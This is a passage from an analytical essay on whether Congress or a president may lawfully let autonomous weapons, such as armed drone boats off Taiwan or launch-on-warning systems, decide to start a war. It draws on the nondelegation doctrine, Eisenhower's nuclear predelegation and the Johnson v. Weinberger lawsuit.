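Newer mines are beginning to resemble drones. The Hammerhead, which General Dynamics is developing for the United States, uses a nearby ship's signature to classify it as hostile or not and, if it is hostile, launches a homing torpedo. Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines, so the Hammerhead could avoid the senior review that an armed boat with similar software would need, as long as the Pentagon calls it a mine.

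Taiwan would also have to lay its mines early, because Chinese aircraft would hunt its minelaying ships once a war began. It has four specialized minelayers and plans for 14. Its current mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kilograms, too much for most drones to carry, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want a lighter one. They also advise Taiwan to decide early whether to mine the likely landing areas.

### A blockade with the links cut

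In a hypothetical example, 40 armed uncrewed boats wait about 60 kilometers off Taiwan's west coast. They are instructed to attack if at least 20 large ships heading toward the island enter a kill box, whether or not the boats are in contact with anyone. Officials wrote the rule for an invasion. China's moves in this example follow the Belfer Center's account of a likely blockade.

On the first day, satellites show ships gathering in Chinese ports, and officials send the boats to their stations. This puts weapons where Chinese ships are likely to come, but it seems cautious and easy to reverse, and few of the people involved would call it a decision to use force.

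On the eighth day, instead of invading, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspections" for ships bound for Taiwan. Its coast guard begins boarding merchant vessels near the island's main ports, while fishing boats from China's maritime militia spread through the strait and destroyers wait farther out. No one has fired when a commander who fears jamming asks for permission to arm the uncrewed boats and gets it, the last decision anyone makes before reports from the strait stop.

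On the tenth day the links fail. The boats then sail home, hold their fire or carry on, depending on a setting that someone, possibly an engineer, chose months earlier. If they hold their fire, China can stop the whole picket from shooting by jamming its links. If they carry on, jamming or an ordinary software fault can leave them operating with nobody able to stop them. More careful engineering may make lost links rarer, but somebody still has to choose what the boats do when the links fail.

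The next morning 22 large ships enter the box. They are coast guard cutters, supply ships and several civilian ferries. China has rehearsed using such ferries to carry troops, and had access to at least 63 of them by 2019, so a designer could reasonably have programmed the boats to count them. The boats attack and sink a cutter and two ferries, which is what the defenders would have wanted in an invasion.

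The rule fails in a blockade because many of the ships in the strait would not be the intended targets. The Belfer Center expects merchant vessels to stay away from an invasion, which would leave mostly military targets and make targeting easier. During a blockade, merchant ships, coast guard vessels and fishing boats would share the same water, and China's militia would deliberately add to the confusion.

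Now suppose Beijing had agreed to suspend the inspections a few hours before the attack, and officials had ordered the boats home, but the order had not reached them. A very short message might still get through. Pettyjohn and Campbell think small undersea craft could report a fleet's position in brief bursts despite jamming, and an order to stop would be shorter than such a report. Making permission to fire expire would be more dependable. The timers at Haiphong armed the mines after three days, and a timer could disarm these boats after 12 hours unless a commander renewed the permission. China could exploit this by jamming for 12 hours and then invading, so commanders might set a short limit during a blockade and a much longer one after missiles had begun to fall.

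The Belfer Center thinks a president would probably refuse to use fully autonomous weapons in a blockade, because it would be hard to program them to be neither too aggressive nor too passive. That is probably right if no such weapons are already in place. In the example, though, officials had sent the boats to meet an invasion, and the boats were still there when a blockade began instead.

### How the answer changes with the owner

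The same decisions fall to different people depending on who owns the boats. The Belfer Center expects that a US president would keep the final say over using such weapons, and notes that the secretary of defense must approve the region's rules of engagement.

| Decision | American boats | Taiwanese boats | Taiwanese boats that need US data and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | President or secretary of defense | Taiwan's president and military | Taiwan, within any conditions of the sale |
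| Activation | Almost certainly the US president | Taiwan's president, or commanders with advance permission | Taiwan, but Washington may be able to withhold data |
| Trigger | US commanders set the rule and engineers encode it | Taiwanese commanders and engineers | Taiwanese commanders, plus the Americans who taught the software to recognize ships |
| Recall | US commanders, if a link works | Taiwanese commanders, if a link works | Taiwanese commanders, perhaps through American systems |

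If uncrewed American boats sank the cutter, the United States would be fighting China although China had not attacked it. The War Powers Resolution's exception for attacks on the country or its armed forces would not obviously apply. If China had destroyed one of the boats first, a president might argue that the exception applied, but it is unsettled whether destroying an uncrewed craft counts as an attack on the armed forces.

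If the boats were Taiwanese, the mistake could still start a war, but American leaders would decide separately whether to join it. Taiwan's constitution gives command of the armed forces to the president and requires the legislature to approve a declaration of war, so Taiwan would face a constitutional problem similar to the American one.

Shared systems make it much harder to determine who is responsible for an attack. If a Taiwanese boat fired on a ferry that an American database had mislabeled as a landing ship, the attack would result from an American error. The United States could also influence an attack without ordering it, by continuing to supply data or cutting it off. US law gives Congress a chance to block a large arms sale, but a later software update or transfer of targeting data does not need a vote.

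The Belfer Center describes a possible joint operation by the United States and Taiwan on Kinmen, a Taiwanese island less than four kilometers from China. Both countries would launch drones, and Taiwanese commanders would order the strikes, so that the United States could damage the invading force without an open battle between American and Chinese forces. This works only if Beijing accepts that strikes ordered by Taiwan are not American attacks. A Chinese commander whose ship has been hit by an American-made drone, launched by Americans and guided with American data, may hold the United States responsible regardless of who ordered the strike.

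### What the Taiwan Relations Act requires

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, after the United States recognized the government in Beijing and announced the end of its defense treaty with Taiwan. The act commits the United States to a policy of supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons and keeping the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but does not oblige it to fight. The president and Congress determine which weapons Taiwan needs.

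The president must inform Congress promptly if a threat to Taiwan's security, or to its social or economic system, endangers American interests. The president and Congress then determine the response "in accordance with constitutional processes." The act also describes an attempt to settle Taiwan's future through "boycotts or embargoes" as a matter of grave concern. In the example, the president's duty to inform Congress would therefore arise no later than the eighth day, when the inspections began, even though nobody had fired.

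This procedure assumes that time will pass between the danger and the American response. If armed American boats were already in place, they might sink a Chinese ship while Congress was still debating. The act supports keeping a capacity to resist, which probably covers buying the boats and stationing them in the region, but it does not expressly authorize the president to let them fire. Congress could approve that in advance, as it did for Taiwan's defense in the Formosa Resolution of 1955. Members have since proposed doing so again.

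### Would an automatic response deter China?

The argument for placing these forces in advance is that they could deter China. Chinese leaders may expect to paralyze Taiwan by destroying its headquarters and cutting its communications, but that attack would be less useful against weapons that need no further orders. The weapons could also reduce doubts about American resolve. President Biden said repeatedly that the United States would defend Taiwan, but President Trump has been more equivocal. Boats with standing instructions to fire would not need a president's decision when the attack came. Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator as deputy secretary of defense, wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day."

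But a threat deters only if the other side believes it. The Belfer Center points out that Washington would struggle to prove that it had programmed its boats to fire on Chinese vessels entering Taiwan's waters. China cannot inspect the code and knows that the United States could change it overnight. China might send in one coast guard ship to see what happened, then several more. If the boats did nothing, the threat would lose its value. If they fired, the two countries could be at war over a coast guard ship. An announced minefield is more believable because everyone knows that its owner can't easily withdraw it, but this also makes it dangerous.

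An automatic response could also trap the United States. Greggo (2024) asks in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?* whether Paparo's plan weakens the long-standing policy of not saying what Washington would do. A plan that still needs a president's order leaves that policy mostly intact, but boats programmed to fire without one would end it. They would also let a Chinese captain, or a Taiwanese politician willing to provoke China, bring the United States into a war.

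If China thought the boats might fire on their own, it would have a reason to destroy them early in a crisis or send its own machines against them. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) warns that American and allied forces defending Taiwan could face autonomous Chinese swarms in the strait. Automatic fire from both sides could then escalate before either government intervened. China's larger drone industry might also let it win a race to build more of these weapons.

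Taiwan can get much of the deterrent value of uncrewed boats without letting them start fighting automatically. The boats deter China because they can sink its ships under heavy jamming, and they can still do that if a person must first order them into action. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to attack satellites and networks first, then launch thousands of missile and air strikes before the fleet crosses. Those strikes would clearly distinguish an invasion from a customs inspection, and Taiwan's leaders would probably have hours to arm the boats. They could authorize several commanders to do so in case the president was dead or unreachable.

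The hardest case for that approach is an invasion that grows out of a blockade. Chinese warships would already be around the island, jamming might have gone on for weeks, and the landing force could set out during what looked like another day of inspections. Taiwan might then have only an hour or two to recognize the change and get an order to the boats. An automatic trigger would be most useful in these conditions, but it would also be most likely to be wrong.

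## Whether Congress may decide on war in advance and in general terms

If armed American boats are to sink an invasion fleet without waiting for Congress to vote, any vote has to come beforehand. Congress could pass a law in peacetime allowing force if certain things happened, and the boats would then act under a decision Congress had already made. Congress has passed such laws since at least 1811, though some members have always argued that the Constitution forbids them.

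### The nondelegation doctrine

Article I of the Constitution gives "all legislative Powers herein granted" to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, the Supreme Court reads this as barring Congress from handing those powers to anyone else. Congress may still leave the president or an agency to work out how a law applies if it supplies an "intelligible principle," a standard that guides and limits their choices. The Court accepts almost any standard. It has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's case comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

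By that test, Congress probably could not let a president start a war anywhere for any reason, but it could easily authorize force in a particular region or against a loosely described threat. Some would apply a looser test to war because it belongs to foreign affairs, where they think Congress may delegate more freely than at home. Others think the decision to go to war is too grave to delegate at all. Michael Ramsey and Matthew Waxman, law professors at the University of San Diego and Columbia, compared both views with the historical record in *Delegating War Powers* and found good support for neither.

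### Rare and narrow before 1945

The Constitutional Convention debated which branch should hold the power to start wars, but apparently never discussed whether Congress could delegate it. James Wilson assured Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that no single man would be able to involve the country in war. That is hard to reconcile with a law leaving the decision to one man, though Wilson may have meant only that Congress had to act first. The legal scholar Michael McConnell argues that the bar on delegation may cover only lawmaking, and that the Framers may not have counted the decision to go to war as lawmaking because in Britain it belonged to the king. But Wilson called the powers of war and peace legislative, and Madison agreed.

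Early Congresses were wary of deciding on war in advance. During the naval conflict with France in 1798, the Senate passed a bill letting President Adams raise an extra army whenever public safety seemed to require it. Representative Brent told the House that a proposal to transfer the right to declare war "in certain contingencies" would strike everyone as outrageous, and that this bill was little better. The House narrowed the bill so that Adams could raise the army only if a foreign power declared war, invaded or was about to invade, and only during the next recess. Congress did let Adams attack French ships on the high seas, but the fighting there had already begun.

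In 1834 Andrew Jackson asked for power to seize French property over an unpaid debt, and Congress refused. A Senate committee, in a report presented by Henry Clay, doubted that Congress could constitutionally delegate the right to order such reprisals. As a senator in 1837, James Buchanan thought it "safer and more constitutional" for Congress to give its opinion after events had happened. But as president two decades later, he asked for advance permission to use force in Mexico, Nicaragua and Panama, and argued that granting it was one way of exercising the power to declare war. Congress gave permission only for a dispute with Paraguay. It is unclear how much the constitutional argument mattered, since many members distrusted both presidents, and Republicans suspected Buchanan of wanting new territory for slavery.

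Congress itself decided whether to enter the country's major wars. The resolutions of 1898, 1917 and 1941 authorized and directed the president to use force. Ramsey and Waxman count seven occasions before the Cold War when Congress formally recognized a state of war, and five when it left the choice to the president.

### Acceptance after 1945

In January 1955 Communist China was shelling small islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. President Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to defend the main island, and both houses agreed within days, almost unanimously. Senator Wayne Morse objected that this was a "predated declaration of war." Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House, worried instead that Eisenhower would seem to admit, by asking, that he didn't already have the power.

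Two years later Congress endorsed the use of force against communist aggression anywhere in the Middle East. Eisenhower had told its leaders that a modern war "might be a matter of hours only." People now make the same argument for automated weapons, with seconds in place of hours. Eisenhower never used either resolution. Their purpose was to make American threats believable, which is also the main purpose of putting armed boats near Taiwan in advance.

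Lyndon Johnson used the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of 1964 to fight in Vietnam, and the objection to delegating war returned as the war went badly. The law professor William Van Alstyne argued that the decision to go to war is "uniquely not delegable at all." Eugene Rostow, another law professor, argued that making Congress wait until hostilities began would be so impractical that the requirement would itself be unconstitutional. Courts avoided the question. In 2003 soldiers, their relatives and members of Congress challenged the Iraq authorization passed the year before, and a federal appeals court held that the dispute was not ready for a ruling. The court added that a harder case might arise if Congress gave a president "absolute discretion" to start a war.

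The conditions in these laws changed along with their number:

| Year | Congress allowed force if | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | A foreign government tried to occupy East Florida, or the local authority agreed to US occupation | Britain never tried |
| 1839 | Britain used arms to enforce its claim to part of Maine | No war |
| 1858 | Paraguay refused to make amends for firing on a US ship | Paraguay settled after a US naval force arrived |
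| 1955 | The president thought it necessary to protect Taiwan from armed attack | No president used it |
| 1964 | A Southeast Asian ally asked for help and the president decided on force | The Vietnam War |
| 2002 | The president thought it necessary because of the threat from Iraq, or to enforce UN resolutions | The Iraq War |

The early laws depended on an event, while the later ones depended mostly on the president's opinion. Because a machine can check for some kinds of event but cannot supply the president's opinion, the laws of 1811 and 1839 are closer models for automated force than anything Congress has passed since 1945.

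Waxman (2024) explains in *May Congress Delegate Its War Power?* that the two scholars take no firm position on where the constitutional limit lies. A judge could cite seventy years of practice to uphold an advance authorization, or objections going back to 1798 to strike one down. The case law would probably matter more than the practice or the objections.

### What the present Supreme Court might say

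The leading case on delegation in foreign affairs is *Curtiss-Wright* (1936). Congress had let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if a ban would help bring peace. The Court upheld the law and reasoned that Congress may leave a president more discretion abroad than at home. But the case was about exports, and the long practice of delegation that the Court relied on did not include decisions to start wars.

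In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general decide whether people convicted of sex offenses before its passage had to register. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined in dissent by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, proposed a much stricter test for such delegations. Justice Alito was also willing to reconsider the doctrine, and Clarke (2026) recounts that Gorsuch's view briefly looked as if it might win. But Gorsuch suggested in his dissent that the stricter test would not apply to much of foreign affairs.

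The Supreme Court declined to adopt the stricter test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding by 6–3 a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Justice Kavanaugh, whose vote reformers had hoped for, joined the majority and wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine plays "an even more limited role" in national security, because the president has constitutional powers of his own there. The justices also broadly agreed, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment highlights, that the more power Congress hands over, the more guidance it must give. These two principles conflict when applied to war. The first favors looser limits on delegation because war is a matter of national security, but the second calls for more guidance because the power to start a war is about as large as any that Congress has.

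In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let President Trump impose tariffs. They based the ruling on the statute's wording, so it did not change the nondelegation doctrine. But Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before concluding that Congress delegated a very large power. The three found no exception to that doctrine for emergencies or for tariffs' effects on foreign affairs.

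In a dissent that Law & Crime quotes, Kavanaugh pointed out that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. Thomas went further and argued that power over external affairs is not a core legislative power, so the nondelegation doctrine does not cover it. Gorsuch replied that Article I makes no such distinction. Reason (2026) adds that Article I lists raising armies among Congress's powers.

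The tariff ruling may not apply to war. The government conceded that a president has no peacetime tariff power without Congress, and no recent administration would concede the same about military force. A clearly worded law allowing force in defined circumstances would probably survive under the tests that most current justices accept. Judges might also decline to hear a challenge to it, as they did over Vietnam and Iraq. Members of Congress would then have good reason to consider carefully whether the bill is constitutional, because they could be the only people who ever decide the question.

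### A law that waits for a fact

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot delegate the power to make a law, but can make a law whose operation depends on someone else's finding of fact. The Court upheld a law that told the president to end duty-free treatment of certain goods, including sugar and coffee, from a country if he found that it taxed American products unfairly. Even the two 1935 decisions accepted this principle.

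The 1811 law on East Florida illustrates the difference. If Congress resolves that the United States will expel any foreign power that occupies the territory, it has chosen war in that event, and all that remains is to learn whether the event has happened. Letting the president fight over East Florida whenever that seems wise would leave the choice to him. Some scholars therefore describe the 1811 law as a limited, conditional declaration of war. But the boundary has never been clear. In 1892, for example, the Court treated the unfairness of a foreign tariff as a fact, although it is partly a matter of opinion.

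Suppose Congress authorizes armed boats to fire if their system detects X. Supporters could call this the purest fact-finding yet, because a president who wants a war may be tempted to find the fact that permits it, while software applies the same test every time and has no stake in the result.

But that wording makes the condition a detection rather than an actual attack. If Congress allows force only in response to a missile attack, the law does not authorize a shot when there was no missile, whereas a law that allows force whenever a system detects a missile also covers false alarms. The false radar track that led a Patriot battery to kill a Navy pilot in 2003 would have met the second condition. Congress would in effect have approved firing at anything that could trigger a false detection, including things nobody had thought of.

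The older cases also assumed that a person would make the finding. A militia law let the president call out state troops in case of invasion or "imminent danger of invasion," and in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether the emergency has arisen. *Judicial Rulings on the War Power* (Fisher, 1999) points out that this authority came from Congress and covered only limited circumstances. Congress allowed a good deal of judgment but named the official who would exercise it.

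*Consumers' Research* provides a loose analogy for relying on a machine's finding. A private nonprofit company projects the phone fund's costs and the carriers' revenue. The government commission reviews the figures, uses them to set the carriers' rate, and has 14 days to make further changes before the rate counts as approved. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement because the commission makes the final decision. In the terms used for weapons, the commission is "on the loop" because it can still intervene. A weapon is not a private company with interests of its own, and courts do not appear to have applied this reasoning to one. But if outside help is acceptable because an official can correct the result, a system that fires within ten seconds is much harder to justify on that ground. Whether a president may rely on a machine in this way is a separate question from whether Congress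 may write the law.

### A missile and a fleet

A missile in flight toward an American city is close to the ideal trigger for force that Congress authorizes in advance. Radar can measure its speed and path, and nobody needs to know what its owner intends. Congress would hardly have to deliberate about whether to stop it. The president may already repel a sudden attack without asking Congress, so a law permitting interception would give the president little or no new power.

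Some judgment remains even here. Sensors can detect that a missile is in flight, but during the boost phase its path toward an American city can only be roughly predicted. The path is much easier to calculate after the engines stop, so a law that allowed force only after that point would come closer to true fact-finding. A law that also allowed retaliation would require findings about who launched the missile and why, along with a decision to fight.

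A fleet "preparing to invade" is a very different trigger, because no sensor can measure preparation to invade. Troops boarding ships may be leaving for an exercise, or their government may be bluffing or still undecided. Software could combine signs such as borrowed ferries, fuel shipments and radio traffic into a probability, but someone would have to decide how high the probability must be before the boats fire. A standard rule from decision theory shows what goes into that choice. If *p* is the probability of an invasion, *H* the harm of attacking a fleet that was not going to invade, and *L* the harm of holding fire against one that was, then firing does less expected harm when:

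*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

Suppose the software puts the chance of invasion at 30 percent. If attacking by mistake and holding fire by mistake are equally bad, the threshold for attacking is 50 percent and the boats hold fire. If holding fire by mistake is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10 percent and they attack. The ships are doing the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the two mistakes are weighted. Setting those weights means comparing an unnecessary war with China to the loss of Taiwan. That is very nearly the decision the Constitution gives to Congress, and in this example whoever configures the software could end up making it.

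The same formula applies to the missile, but the choice between the two thresholds seldom matters there. Once several sensors have followed a warhead for a few minutes, the probability will usually be close to zero or one.

Congress could replace "preparing to invade" with a count of ships entering a fixed area, like the rule in the hypothetical blockade of Taiwan. Congress would then have made the choice itself, and the machine would only count ships. However, the boats could still sink ferries during a customs inspection.

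A reasonable reply is that Congress has often used conditions that call for judgment, such as "imminent danger of invasion", and that "preparing to invade" would probably count as an intelligible principle. That seems right if the president has to make the finding, because the law would then be an ordinary delegation. Its defenders need to argue that the finding is a mere fact only when no person makes it, and that argument is unconvincing for a trigger like "preparing to invade".

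### Does paying for a weapon approve its use?

A president might claim that Congress had approved automatic fire by funding weapons designed for it. An interceptor that must launch within seconds of detecting a missile is useless if it has to wait for a vote, so a Congress that funds such a weapon presumably expects it to fire without a vote. Justice Department lawyers reasoned similarly after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, arguing in a memorandum that Congress had tacitly approved the CIA's covert operations by continuing to fund them.

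The early precedents are weaker. Congress paid for troops in 1789 and 1790, and Washington used them against Native American tribes in the Ohio Valley, where fighting was already under way. But he would not go on the offensive in the Southwest without specific approval, although money and soldiers were available. In 1889 Congress paid to keep warships at Samoa during a dispute with Germany, but several members said the money gave the president no authority to fight, according to Ramsey and Waxman.

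The War Powers Resolution bars inferring approval from a spending law unless the law states that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. An ordinary line in a defense budget does not state this, so it cannot support the funding argument.

One Congress cannot bind the next. In 2000 the Justice Department argued that Congress had authorized the 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo to continue by passing a law to pay for it, even though that law lacked the statement the War Powers Resolution requires. On this view, a later Congress may approve a war in any way that is clear enough. Critics answer that a later Congress can still approve a war through a budget, and that the Resolution only rules out inferring approval from a budget that doesn't state it.

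Even the Justice Department's reasoning would not help much with an automated weapon. Members who voted for the Kosovo money knew which war they were paying for, but an interceptor or a drone boat may fire years after the vote, at an enemy and on an occasion that members cannot identify. They may vote for it as a deterrent, or for the jobs it brings to their states. Members who could not find out how commanders would use the Replicator drones can hardly have approved a firing rule that nobody had shown them.

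## Whether a president may hand the decision to a subordinate or a machine

Even when Congress has authorized force, someone has to decide when to use it. A president who passes that decision to a lower official is subdelegating it. Dwight Eisenhower did this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In the 1980s a computer specialist asked the federal courts whether a president could also leave the decision to a machine, but they closed the case without answering.

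### Passing power to other officials

No president could personally make every decision that US law assigns to the office. A 1951 statute, section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, therefore lets the president delegate them to the head of a department or to another official whose appointment needs Senate approval. The president must delegate in writing, publish the delegation in the Federal Register, and remains responsible for what the official does. The statute doesn't limit any power to delegate that presidents already had. Secret military delegations presumably rest on that older power, since the statute requires publication.

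Courts have occasionally required the president's own judgment. In *Runkle v. United States* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a president had to decide personally whether to approve a court-martial's sentence dismissing an Army officer, and that an order from the War Department did not show he had done so. Later courts read the case narrowly and do not appear to have applied it to the use of force.

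The 1951 statute covers officials, not machines. A president who relied on a machine would probably deny having delegated anything and argue that the machine was only carrying out an order.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower began letting commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace. He issued a broader authorization in May 1957, then approved and revised detailed instructions based on it between January 1959 and May 1960. The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the text of the instructions, though censors had removed parts of it.

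They could act only if events were clearly moving too fast for the president to decide on the particular case, according to the National Security Archive (2001), the research institute that obtained the documents. What they could do then depended on the event. A 1964 White House summary, which the National Security Archive published earlier, sets out the main cases:

| Event | What commanders could do | Duty to reach the president first |
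|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to fire missiles at the United States | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| A major attack on US forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons on the attacking forces, but on Soviet territory only if the United States was also under attack | Make every effort, as far as the survival of the command allowed |
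| A Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Strategic Air Command could attack Soviet territory | The same |

The first case resembles an automatic defense, and Eisenhower worried about it least. He called nuclear fire at distant military targets "a very much less serious matter" than fire that would kill civilians. The second case required much more judgment from commanders. It also covered conventional attacks, so if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without hearing from Washington.

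Eisenhower tried to limit that freedom through the wording. Commanders could respond only to attacks on "major" US forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective," not to "minor" incidents. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out." That December he insisted that his commanders get his approval before passing it further down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. In November 1959 he asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

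An early draft, summarized in the website President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately. Some of the surviving instructions also required a high degree of certainty before retaliation. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, Strategic Air Command had to establish, by procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred," and be unable to contact the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructed that commander to warn bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. Eisenhower's staff may later have replaced both documents.

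President Kennedy tacitly kept the arrangement, and President Lyndon Johnson approved nearly the same instructions in March 1964. That year the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, but Johnson never corrected his denial.

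Eisenhower's instructions are the most important American precedent for delegating the decision. They show that presidents were willing to delegate it but do not establish that doing so was lawful. They were so secret that only six or seven commanders were supposed to read them, and no court reviewed them.

### What delegation costs, and what Congress may require

*(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (Deeks 2024, *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*) treats Eisenhower's grant as one of many national security delegations that scholars have neglected. Besides the risks she named in her interview, such as the loss of civilian control, Deeks points out that lower officials usually know less about the wider diplomatic situation. For example, a general under attack in Germany might not have known that an ambassador was about to settle the dispute.

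Delegation also has benefits. Eisenhower's instructions reduced an enemy's incentive to try to paralyze the United States by killing its president. They also allowed commanders facing immediate destruction to respond without waiting for orders that might never arrive.

It is unclear how far Congress can regulate these arrangements. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, which supports a law about who may order them to fire. A president could argue that choosing which officer carries out an order is part of being commander in chief. Deeks reports that presidents have resisted even limits that seem reasonable, and have sometimes delegated powers in ways that departed from Congress's terms.

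Requiring the president to report delegations to Congress would be easier to defend than forbidding them, because the president would remain free to delegate. It would also be useful in practice, because Deeks found that Congress, and sometimes the president, did not know about all the delegations in force. A new president could inherit a predecessor's standing permission without being told. If that permission were a setting in a weapon's software, even the officials who briefed the new president might overlook it.

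### Launch on warning

Missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, so a country that waits for an attack to land may lose them. Launch on warning avoids this by firing them while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Eisenhower's retaliation order to Strategic Air Command required an attack to have already happened, but launch on warning relies on sensor and computer reports of one still under way. If a report proves false, missiles can't be called back as bombers can.

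The policy had critics inside the government. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, a military officer on President Carter's National Security Council staff, argued that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the country's missiles were under attack. He also thought the strike would achieve little, because the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" and their explosions could destroy other American missiles arriving later. He recommended canceling the option, but his superiors did not take his advice.

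Earlier failures of the warning system supported him. Borning (1987) noted several occasions when it mistakenly indicated that Soviet missiles were on their way. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused this twice in four days. The communications system tested itself by constantly sending filler messages in the same format as attack warnings, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random numbers replaced the zeros, and bomber crews started their engines. People then established that no attack was under way.

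### Clifford Johnson's lawsuit

On February 29, 1984, Clifford Johnson sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, asking a federal court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime. Johnson, a computer professional from London who lived in California, objected to American cruise missiles in his home city. He had no lawyer, but the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility advised him. The computer scientist Peter Neumann (1985) circulated the main part of the complaint in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an early online digest.

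The complaint alleged that the time to respond was too short for "competent judgment by the President or by his agents." That wording could cover a president who has three minutes to approve a launch and relies entirely on what the computer displays, as well as a computer that fires missiles by itself.

Johnson argued that launch on warning violated the Constitution by surrendering Congress's power to declare war, because a computer error could start a nuclear war before Congress met. He also argued that it unconstitutionally took away the president's ability to command the armed forces. In a separate count, he cited the duty under the UN Charter to settle disputes peacefully.

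A district judge dismissed the case in July 1984, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard Johnson's appeal in San Francisco on July 10, 1985. The transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), is probably the fullest courtroom discussion of whether a machine may start a war. The judges had to treat Johnson's factual allegations as true because the government had not yet answered the complaint. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, had trouble saying whether the system already existed or was only, in the complaint's words, openly threatened and "certainly possible."

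One judge asked whether Congress could solve the problem by approving launch on warning. Brisson conceded that approval would defeat the first claim, since courts had rejected challenges to the Vietnam War on the ground that Congress had supported it. But she argued that it would not defeat the second, because a president could not give the commander in chief's discretion to a computer even if Congress agreed. She also accepted that neither claim would apply once a war had begun.

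The second claim goes much further than the first. If it were correct, no advance authorization from Congress, however narrow, would be enough for automatic retaliation in peacetime. The claim would also raise doubts about Eisenhower's instructions, unless the Constitution lets a president give discretion to a general but not to a machine.

The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether judges should rule on launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision." He relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to the elected branches. *Baker v. Carr* (1962) lists the doctrine's tests, including whether the Constitution assigns the matter to another branch and whether judges have a workable standard for deciding it. Penrose argued that military and diplomatic affairs belonged to Congress and the president.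 A judge replied that this was a constitutional question because the Constitution gives only Congress the power to declare war.

When Penrose said the case did not concern a declaration of war, a judge restated Johnson's theory to him. Under that theory, the United States could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone," because a computer would determine whether to strike. Putting the system into operation would be a decision to fight if something happened beyond any leader's control, and the president would have made that decision without Congress.

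This restatement shows that Johnson could plead both of his claims, but that strengthening one weakens the other. If switching the system on is the decision to fight, the president has made that decision personally, and the fault is leaving out Congress, which Congress could remedy. If the decision comes later, when the computer reports an attack, the president has delegated it, and a vote in Congress might not help.

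Penrose also argued that Congress had approved the capability by paying for it, but a judge rejected that reasoning. Penrose did admit that courts could, on suitable facts, decide whether a president had taken the country to war without Congress.

The government had more success arguing that speed was necessary. A judge imagined foreign bombers over American soil in about 1940, and Penrose agreed that the president could send up interceptors, or even attack the bombers' airfield, without waiting for Congress. He added that a missile from a submarine near Washington might arrive in three minutes, and that under Johnson's theory Congress and the president together could not build a system to respond to it. One judge thought such a system might deter an attack. In the bomber example, however, the attack was really happening and someone had identified the bombers. Johnson feared, as the judge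 acknowledged, that the United States would respond to an attack that wasn't happening and so start the war itself.

Brisson cited a 1980 Senate report to show how often warnings were wrong. In it, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported 3,703 routine "missile display conferences" between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day. In each, officers conferred about a sensor reading, and every reading came from some physical event or from a change to the sensors. Brisson called these false alerts, but that overstates their danger, because they did not bring the country close to launching. They are better evidence of how much sorting people did. If a computer had sorted readings at the same rate for ten years, keeping the chance of any false launch below 1 percent would have required it to mistake no more than about one reading in 2.5 million for an attack.

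The judges also asked about interceptors. Brisson said Johnson objected only to retaliatory missiles, and that his case did not cover the Reagan administration's planned missile shield, nicknamed Star Wars. The concession was sensible because mistaken retaliation is far more dangerous, but it does not follow from Johnson's second claim. If a president may not give military discretion to a computer, it should matter little whether the computer shoots at a city or at a foreign rocket that turns out to be carrying a satellite. Because of the concession, Johnson's case has little bearing on Golden Dome.

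### How the courts disposed of it

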